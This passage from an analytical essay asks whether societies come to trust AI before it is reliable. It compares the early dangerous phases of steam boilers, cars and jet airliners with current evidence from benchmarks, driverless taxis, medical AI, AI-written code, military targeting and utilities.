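The competence case has therefore been partly right so far. Better models make fewer mistakes, estimate their own success rate more accurately and break fewer rules. They have made much less progress in giving the same result each time on hard tasks and in showing which of their results are wrong. Even where models have improved, the test results fall far short of showing whether one could run a waterworks, because the tests are too small and contain the wrong kinds of situation.

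By the rule of three, a flawless record across the 130 τ-bench runs (26 tasks, five runs each) could only rule out failure rates above about 2.3 per cent. A flawless record across the 825 GAIA runs could rule out rates above 0.4 per cent. *Humanity's First Exam* asked each question six times, for 3,264 answers, and if all were correct the limit would fall to about 0.1 per cent. These limits are too low, because repeated runs of one task are not independent. The town that can accept one wrong hour in a century would need about 2.6 million hours without an error.

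Errors in the answer key would limit what larger tests could show. In τ-bench, nearly half of the airline tasks were faulty, and some agents looked overconfident because their correct answers were marked wrong. If one answer in a thousand in the key is wrong, a perfect system scores 99.9 per cent, and a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks scores almost the same. To tell them apart, researchers need a key that is more reliable than the systems they are testing.

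An even larger problem is that a falling error rate may reflect improvement only in ordinary situations. Suppose the waterworks controller is wrong in one ordinary hour in a million and in half the hours of a three-day flood that happens once in thirty years. Over thirty years, it would be wrong for about a quarter of an hour in ordinary conditions and for 36 hours during the flood. If engineers made it ten times better in ordinary conditions, the total would fall from 36.3 hours to 36.0. A benchmark without floods would show the same change as a tenfold improvement.

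The main gap in these experiments is that they don't test whether a more competent controller would also handle the flood better. Failing tools and changed date formats are mild disturbances, and most models scored nearly perfectly on them, so we can't tell from the scores which systems would survive a real crisis.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that deliberately change the environment, run every task many times, and are repeated regularly as the world changes. They also suggest that organizations require minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with higher minimums for more independent agents. But they warn that people could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early. A council might end the night shift because of a good score, which would take the controller past the trust threshold without lowering its failure rate in a flood.

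## Whether earlier technologies were trusted before they were safe

AI has been in wide use for only a few years, too short a time to show how long an unreliable phase lasts. Steam boilers, cars and jet airliners have much longer records. All three killed many people early on and later became much safer, so we can ask how soon people relied on them and how long the danger lasted. "Safe" here means the much lower level of risk that societies later insisted on. This is a weaker meaning than in the automation claim, because no boiler or car could have ended a civilization.

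### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the danger of explosion too great. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). High-pressure engines first came into wide use on steamboats, where exploding boilers scalded people to death or threw them into the water. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. A later historian put the deaths at 3,270.

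Engineers knew a lot about how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but little about what happens in a boiler. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, the devices failed partly because nobody understood the causes of explosions, and partly because owners and operators overrode them to get more work out of an engine.

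Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning to save time, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A boiler could therefore run hard for days and then explode while the boat was stopped. A pump that ran independently of the drive shaft solved the problem, but boats did not widely adopt it until the years before 1852.

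People trusted steamboats on the basis of ordinary experience. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on boiler safety, said that he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order. At the death rate of the late 1820s, someone who travelled 10,000 miles on the western rivers had about one chance in 500 of dying in an explosion. Nearly every traveller would have had an experience like Benton's, so his was very weak evidence that steamboats were safe.

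Langlois and colleagues combined lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. Their annual figures give these totals:

| | 1825–1829 | 1856–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled by all passengers and crew | 449 million | 13.7 billion |
| Explosions | 17 | 25 |
| Deaths in explosions | 88 | 402 |
| Deaths per million person-miles | 0.20 | 0.03 |

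Deaths per mile travelled fell by about 85 per cent, but people travelled thirty times as far, so more than four times as many died. Kuenker, in a dissertation on disasters in this period, describes how Americans came to rely more and more on steamboats and railways while accidents on them continued to kill people.

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838. Inspectors had to check boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on safety. The second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also capped the working pressure, introduced licences for engineers and required a safety valve in a locked case.

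Deaths in explosions on the western rivers fell from 238 in 1852 to 10 in 1853. Some of this drop was luck, since there were 114 deaths in 1854, but the law clearly helped. The researchers estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853 than there were, but less than twice as many in 1860. The law therefore seems to have sped up an improvement that was already under way.

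Steamboats may not have made travel more dangerous overall. Langlois and colleagues cite reasons to think that stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were considerably more dangerous than steamboats. If so, passengers were sensible to board, even though the boilers could have been much safer. But the comparison is uncertain because the steamboat figures leave out fires and collisions with sunken trees.

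The 1852 law didn't cover factory boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States during the 1880s. Engines typically ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 by 1890, so owners were using stronger boilers partly to get more power. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME published its first boiler code about ten years later, over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers. It reports that 49 of the 50 states eventually adopted parts of the code by law. Boilers and other pressure vessels killed about 13 people a year in North America over the ten years from 1992, according to ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports to err is human*.

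Britain enforced strict boiler standards decades before the United States did. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. Both countries had the same technology and commercial reasons to take risks, so the difference supports the view that institutions can shorten a dangerous phase. But British institutions didn't prevent that phase. A parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections in 1817, and nobody put the recommendation into effect.

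### Road deaths and income

With boilers we can compare two countries, but with cars we can compare dozens. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied road deaths in 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They separated the death rate into two parts:

deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

As a country grows richer, its people buy more vehicles, and each vehicle kills fewer people. Whether the death rate rises depends on which change is faster. In one of the study's main models, at an income of about $4,000 a head, each 1 per cent rise in income brought about 1.6 per cent more vehicles per person and 0.9 per cent fewer deaths per vehicle. Deaths per person therefore rose by about 0.7 per cent. Above about $13,700, the same rise in income brought only 0.2 per cent more vehicles and 1.2 per cent fewer deaths per vehicle, so deaths per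 person fell by about 1 per cent. (These are 1985 international dollars, which allow for differences in prices between countries.)

The researchers gave each country its own baseline, so the curve reflects changes within countries rather than differences between rich and poor ones. They also allowed for regional trends over time. Deaths per person peaked at an income of about $8,600, which Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World* describes as roughly the income of most European countries in the early 1970s. In other versions of the model, the peak fell between about $4,800 and $10,800. If past trends continued, India would not reach its peak until 2042.

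Deaths per motor vehicle fell as countries grew richer, except at very low incomes, and deaths per mile of steamboat travel also fell. Total deaths from both still rose because use grew faster than safety improved. A technology can therefore go through a dangerous early phase even while it is becoming safer.

The road study is the closest thing we have to repeated trials of a whole society adopting a dangerous machine. Countries adopted cars at different times, under different governments and with different customs. A test of convergence would need about 60 unrelated cases, and although there are more countries than that, they are far from unrelated because they bought cars from the same manufacturers and copied each other's roads, traffic laws and medical care.

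The study also assumes part of what a test of convergence would have to show, because it fits a single income curve to all 88 countries and lets them differ only in their baseline and regional trend. This method can show a typical pattern, but not whether every country followed it. Many of the poorer countries had not reached the estimated peak by 1999.

Seat belts and safer road designs already existed when some countries adopted cars late. Yet at any given income, road deaths per person rose over time in India and Latin America while they fell in rich countries. Kopits and Cropper suggest that poorer countries could prevent many deaths with known measures, such as separating pedestrians from traffic. So a society can go through an unsafe phase even when others already know how to shorten it.

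### Airliners by generation

Aviation is the most encouraging of the three cases. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations and gives ten-year average accident rates for each. The averages for the third and fourth generations run to 2025. Those for the first and second end in about 1981 and 2008, when each generation was down to little more than a million flights a year:

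| Generation | First in service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot and the controls | 0.04 | 0.10 |

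Technology is only part of the explanation, because training, regulation and airline management also improved, and the early generations of aircraft flew mostly before those improvements. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, since both averages cover the same decade. Even then, airlines may use older aircraft on different routes or maintain them differently. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since it makes most of the fourth-generation aircraft in service.

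Still, automation probably explains much of the latest improvement. In fourth-generation aircraft, computers can prevent manoeuvres that would cause a loss of control. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower than the third generation's, with none in the last decade. Airlines have added this automation but still keep two pilots on board as a fallback.

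These averages are much less informative about the first years of each generation. Airbus starts each series in the generation's tenth year of service and doesn't print the starting values. A high early crash rate can be almost invisible in such an average. Suppose a new aircraft has one fatal crash in its first 100,000 flights and one more in the next 4.9 million. Its early rate is 10 per million flights, but its ten-year average is only 0.4.

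Some individual aircraft models have had trouble early in service. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. The A320, which began the fourth generation of jets in 1988, had three fatal crashes in its first four years. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 and crashed twice in its first two years, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Certification is supposed to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had classified a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic. Airbus counts the MAX in the third generation, whose average accident rate includes decades of flights by other aircraft.

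The only broader comparison of early years is weak evidence. It comes from a user on the forum Aviation Stack Exchange, who asked *Are new airliners less safe than older the two first years*. The user read a chart in a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz as showing that the newest generation of airliners did worse in its first year or two than every earlier generation except the first. New aircraft make few flights at first, so a single crash can produce a very high accident rate. It's therefore unclear whether each generation started out safer than the last, although each has ended up safer.

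The three cases suggest very different lengths for the dangerous phase:

| Technology | Wide use began | Effective control | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, United States | 1810s | 1852 | 35–40 years |
| Factory boilers, Britain | Early 1800s | Late 1800s | 60–90 years |
| Factory boilers, United States | Early 1800s | After 1915 | A century |
| Cars, western Europe | 1920s | Early 1970s | 50 years |
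| Jet airliners | 1950s | 1980s | 30 years |

The dates are rough because safety improved gradually, and a stricter standard would give later end dates. For example, in 1865 three boilers on the steamship *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died, 13 years after the law that supposedly brought such boilers under control. The end date for jets, the arrival of the third generation, is the most arbitrary. Jets may have had a shorter phase because airlines and regulators already had decades of experience with propeller aircraft.

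### Technologies that waited

In some cases safety came first. Before the 1850s, factories used hoists mainly for goods, because a platform fell if its rope broke. Elisha Otis then designed a brake with a spring that the weight of the platform kept bent. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and drove into notches in the guide rails. He demonstrated it in New York in 1854 by having someone cut the rope while he stood on the platform, and his first passenger lift opened in 1857. Lifts still had accidents, but engineers had dealt with the most obvious danger before the public used them widely.

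Otis had an easier problem than the boiler engineers. Everyone knew what would happen when a rope broke, and he could test his remedy in a few seconds. The claim about automation concerns rare failures in unfamiliar conditions, which are more like a boiler running dry at the dock than a rope breaking.

Regulators have sometimes delayed a product without knowing exactly what harm they were preventing. The drug thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries, and caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it in 1960 because she considered the safety evidence inadequate. The drug was still not on sale there when doctors identified the harm in late 1961, although some American women had received it in trials.

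This is strong evidence that a society can resist an unsafe technology while others adopt it. But Kelsey's delay was so valuable partly because people elsewhere were taking the drug, which revealed its effects. If every country had waited, someone would still have had to discover the harm through better testing or by giving the drug to patients. A civilization alone on its planet faces the same problem because it has no other civilization to learn from.

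Safety rules can also slow a technology without stopping it. Leveson describes how Britain regulated high-voltage electricity more strictly than the United States did in the late nineteenth century. Installation cost more and the industry grew more slowly, but many British engineers thought the rules reduced fires and injuries. They described American electrical accidents as "so common as to be part and parcel of the system".

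Some societies have rejected a technology or limited how much they depended on it. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but its voters decided in 1978 not to open it, and it never operated. Hong Kong had 80 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1999, against 779 in the United States, according to Kopits and Cropper. Austria could get electricity from other sources, and Hong Kong had excellent public transport. Refusal is harder when a technology has no substitute, or when a rival would gain by adopting it.

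Restraint can also fade once a technology looks trustworthy. In the early 1990s Leveson attributed the small number of computer-related accidents to engineers' caution about giving computers control of dangerous equipment. A Canadian power company, for instance, wrote only about 6,000 lines of simple code for a system to shut down a nuclear reactor, and added hardware to guard against some software errors. But the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware safeguards, which had worked, because they believed software could replace them. Patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some died before the company put hardware safeguards back.

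### The failures people remember

Boilers, cars and airliners are a biased sample of technologies. Researchers can study their dangerous years because so many people died that governments and insurers kept count. Machines that were harmless from the start, or too dangerous for anyone to adopt, left no long record of deaths.

This can make an early dangerous phase look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 technologies come into wide use and 30 of them have such a phase. If historians write about all 30 but only five of the other 70, readers will find a dangerous phase in 30 of 35 histories, or 86 per cent. The three cases above show that such phases happen and sometimes last a long time, but we can't infer from them how common they are.

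Spectacular accidents also distort people's sense of risk. In the late 1820s, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.20 people per million person-miles. In the mid-1920s, American cars killed about 0.18 per million vehicle-miles. The units differ, but Langlois and colleagues regard the risks as similar. They argue that sudden disasters close to home did more to prompt regulation than any calculation of total losses. They also note that in the 1980s Americans thought flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer.

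This bias may have a useful side, because spectacular disasters gave supporters of boiler laws the public backing they needed. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed the second law. Deaths spread over many years might not have persuaded Congress to act.

Another bias makes the past look safer than it may have been, because historians can only study technologies that their civilization survived. If a technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to write about it. Humanity's survival through steam, cars and aircraft is therefore weak evidence that it would survive every new technology.

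### One failure at a time

Boiler explosions were terrible for the people nearby, but as ASME notes, their consequences were local. When one boat sank, the others kept running. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying explosions, at times by bursting boilers in a quarry. It disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Yet the separate edition of its report ran to only 500 copies, and many people learned of the findings only when the government printed 10,000 copies of a summary in 1849. The United States could withstand learning this slowly because no single explosion threatened the country.

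Steam, cars and aircraft all became safer largely because people learned from accidents. If investigators learn enough from each accident to remove a tenth of the remaining risk, 22 accidents reduce the risk to about a tenth of its original level (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). Nobody can learn this way if the first accident kills everyone. Leveson saw this limit in computer-controlled systems that could cause large-scale destruction, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

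A society might still learn from smaller failures before a large one. If a storm causes an automated grid to fail in one town, engineers can prepare the national grid for storms. Learning from local failures helps less with a common-mode failure, which may give no local warning.

Some earlier technologies did fail across whole countries or the whole planet. In the 1930s manufacturers began replacing poisonous refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor very toxic. CFCs were safer in homes, but they also damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists worked out the danger in 1974, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. The damage built up slowly enough for people to detect and stop it, whereas a failure of the water and power supply could kill people within days or weeks.

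The Irish famine of the 1840s is closer to the collapse that the automation claim describes. About a third of Ireland's people depended almost entirely on potatoes, many of them on a single variety. Potatoes had fed a growing population for decades, but from 1845 a new disease destroyed much of the crop in several seasons. About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. The failure was still only partial, because other countries could take in emigrants and had food to send, though far too little of it reached the hungry. If every country depended on the same automated systems and they all failed together, no country could send food or take in survivors.

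## Whether AI is being trusted before it is reliable

Historians can say roughly when steamboats and airliners became safe, but it is too early to do the same for AI because people are still handing work over to it. We can already check, though, whether people trust it more than the evidence supports. In each case, it helps to know what people handed over, what they knew beforehand about the machine's reliability, and what would take over if it failed.

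### Driverless taxis

Waymo gave a machine the whole job of driving, but it did so slowly. The project began at Google in 2009 and first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In California, it also needed permission. According to the state's public utilities commission (CPUC, 2026), a company must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in what conditions its cars will drive, and the DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV can also revoke permits, and according to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

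By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. Over the whole distance, that means about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar reduction of 81 per cent over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024.

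This is strong evidence about ordinary accidents on city streets. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because 271 million miles is just short of the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show with confidence that it matches human drivers. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles may be poor evidence about the cars now on the road. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had problems.

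Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. By the following May, some of its cars had driven into closed construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars, all of which had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, after Waymo made changes. But the cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. Another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic.

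On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city and filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Every Waymo runs much the same software, so this was a common-mode fault. Few of the cars encountered a closed lane on any given day, so they didn't all fail at once.

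Shared software can also make repairs faster. The second recall concerned cars that failed to obey people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had updated the fleet before it filed the notice. But Waymo's first changes didn't keep the cars out of construction zones. Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations regulators are now investigating happened after the update.

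The country barely depends on driverless taxis. Waymo's remote staff can help a car that gets stuck, and nearly all its passengers could travel some other way. When freeway rides stopped, passengers' journeys became slower without disrupting the country.

The remote staff are a weaker fallback in a crisis, because a team large enough for separate failures can be far too small for simultaneous ones. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo had to take its cars off the road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to cars that couldn't drive without working traffic lights. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, who fell behind because so many requests came at once. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars usually has ten requesting help at a time, and the company employs enough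 people to help thirty. If a blackout makes 300 cars request help together, 270 of them have to wait in the street.

### Hospitals with and without a trial

Breast screening is the best example of testing AI before trusting it. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this system or one in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Radiologists still read the mammograms in both groups, so the hospitals had handed only some of the checking to AI.

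The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening, or within two years of the last one. Many of these are cancers that a screening might have caught. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds the numbers of cancers found at screening:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
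| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Before the trial, the researchers decided that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The AI therefore passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

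A system that works in one place may need adjusting in another. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. But when researchers ran it at 12 working sites, they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a case because the new images differed too much from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They discovered this safely because the AI did not influence patients' care during the test.

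Makers can test an AI system before release even when no specialist will review its results. Sánchez describes one such program, which checks for diabetic eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87 per cent of cases and met targets set in advance with the American drug regulator.

Hundreds of American hospitals reversed this order with the sepsis tool described earlier, installing it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez explains that the staff hadn't noticed because doctors see alerts one patient at a time, and nobody can judge an error rate across thousands of patients that way.

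The doctors' own judgement was the fallback, but it works only if they notice when the machine is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent in the most experienced group and from 80 to 20 per cent in the least experienced. The effect may be smaller in real clinics, since the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's health was at stake.

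Even so, the experiment shows why there can be little difference between advice and control. Suppose the waterworks controller only advises an operator, who approves each dose. If the controller is wrong for nine hours a year and the operator catches half of its mistakes, the town still gets the wrong dose for four or five hours a year, far more than the safety threshold of one hour in a century.

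Doctors may also lose skill when they work with AI every day. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, using AI makes doctors less able to take over when it fails, even if it usually works well.

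People can also trust a machine too little. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, while those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't test why doctors with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed good advice.

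### Who writes the code

AI companies have handed much of their own programming to AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

Agents at OpenAI are much less dependable when they work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they finished, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the estimate was 35 per cent, and success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the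 code that runs finished models for users.

These figures come from different companies and measure different things, so they need not conflict. Suppose an agent gets ten programming tasks, finishes five alone and finishes the other five after a person corrects it. It has written all of the code but succeeded unaided only half the time. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't show that a company trusts AI to work unsupervised. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also includes a statement from OpenAI that humans remain central to AI development.

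Programming is a fairly safe job to hand over to AI early, because programmers can test code before they use it and can usually undo a bad change. But the volume of code makes careful checking harder. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day checking code would need more than 45 hours to check that much as carefully. People must therefore be reading it less closely or leaving more of the checking to machines, which tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

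An AI company's experience with its code matters here, even though that code isn't a critical function, because the software that runs power stations and hospitals could come to be written the same way, by engineers with less time to notice a rare fault and less practice at fixing one.

### Targets in the Iran war

The most serious possible case of early trust is military. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

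The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

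A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how carefully people checked them, because many reviewers can work at once. If each target took one person an hour to check, the military would have needed about 42 people working around the clock. Judging the review would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target and whether they had up-to-date information, and neither is public.

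There were earlier reasons to doubt part of the system. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The military may have greatly improved Maven by 2026, and recognizing tanks is a different problem from knowing that a building is a school. If old intelligence caused the strike, better image recognition might not have prevented it.

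Minab is therefore not a proven case of AI failure, but it does show that a fallback has to work before the harm is done. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way a programmer can undo a bad change, so the only protection is a person with enough time and information to refuse.

Maven also only partly fits the idea of the unreliable phase, because no town would lose its water or power if it stopped working. The danger comes from acting on its mistakes, as in Garrett's war scenario, rather than from being unable to do without it.

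### Power, water and air traffic

AI has much less direct control over the services that keep people alive. Power companies use it mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and water companies use it to find leaks and predict which pumps will fail. In 2025 PJM, which operates the largest power grid in the United States, began working with Google on AI tools to speed up its review of requests to connect new power plants. Mistakes in this work can waste money or delay a power plant, but human operators and control equipment that long predates modern AI still run the grid from second to second.

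In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as valves and switches. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety, to design systems to fail safely, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. This advice is voluntary, so a water company, unlike an aircraft maker, doesn't have to prove that its system is safe before using it.

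The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a reason for this caution. It concludes that current methods can reduce AI's failure rate, but not to the level many high-stakes uses require. It also warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will perform in practice.

Air traffic control shows that a society can depend on automation that doesn't use AI. In August 2023 the computer that processes flight plans for British airspace received a plan containing two places with the same code. It couldn't resolve the ambiguity, so it shut down. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was far slower, and more than 700,000 passengers faced delays or cancellations. No aircraft crashed, because controllers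 could still talk to pilots and limit the number of planes in the air.

A larger series of failures came in November 2026. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and that Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organizations are hurrying to fix security flaws that it has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such a fix.

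The outages are therefore evidence of how much people depend on computers, but little evidence of how reliable AI is. They also show how useful it is to have a safe way to stop. An aviation authority can ground planes for a day with little danger, though at great expense. A hospital can't stop treating patients, and a city can't go without water for long. If people hand those services to AI, they won't be able to pause them the way Waymo could pause its freeway rides.

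### Whether the phase has begun

The hospitals that bought the sepsis tool trusted AI before they knew it was reliable, and the military may have too. But the unreliable phase also requires that critical functions depend on the AI, and public evidence doesn't show this for any country's power, water or food supply. If every AI model stopped working tomorrow, many companies would lose money and some hospitals would work more slowly, but the pumps and power stations would probably keep running. On that evidence, the phase has not begun at the scale of a whole society.

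Medicine and software are the sectors to watch. Medicine is a critical function, and hospitals have already widely used at least one poor AI tool. Doctors can still work without such tools, but the colonoscopy study suggests that they may become less able to. Programmers' ability to work without AI could weaken sooner, since AI already writes most of the code at some companies. If they could no longer repair the software behind a critical function without AI, that function would depend on AI even if AI never operated it.

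Nobody knows how close any sector is to that point. Waymo publishes its miles, but IIHS notes that other driverless car companies don't, so no one can calculate their crash rates. There is even less public information about utilities. A water company doesn't usually announce which AI models its suppliers use, how much of its control software AI wrote, or whether neighbouring companies rely on the same model. Military users have good reasons to reveal still less.

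A company could measure its dependence on AI by switching it off for a week and seeing what stopped. Without such drills, it might not notice when it can no longer run without the AI. Suppose a waterworks needs twelve trained people to run it by hand and has twenty. If one retires each year and the company trains no replacements, after nine years it will have eleven, one too few. The company will have come to depend on the AI without anyone deciding that it should, even if the AI has worked perfectly throughout.

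## How long the phase would last

The waterworks that loses one trained person a year can no longer run by hand after nine years. If its controller has become safe by then, the town never enters the unreliable phase. If the controller takes twenty years to become safe, the phase lasts eleven years. The length therefore depends on how fast failure rates fall and how fast dependence grows.

Boilers, cars and airliners took between 30 years and a century to become safe, but they may be a poor guide to AI, which is improving much faster. Researchers have measured that improvement in detail, but nobody has comparable figures for how much people depend on AI, so any estimate of the phase's length is partly guesswork.

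### Tasks measured in human time

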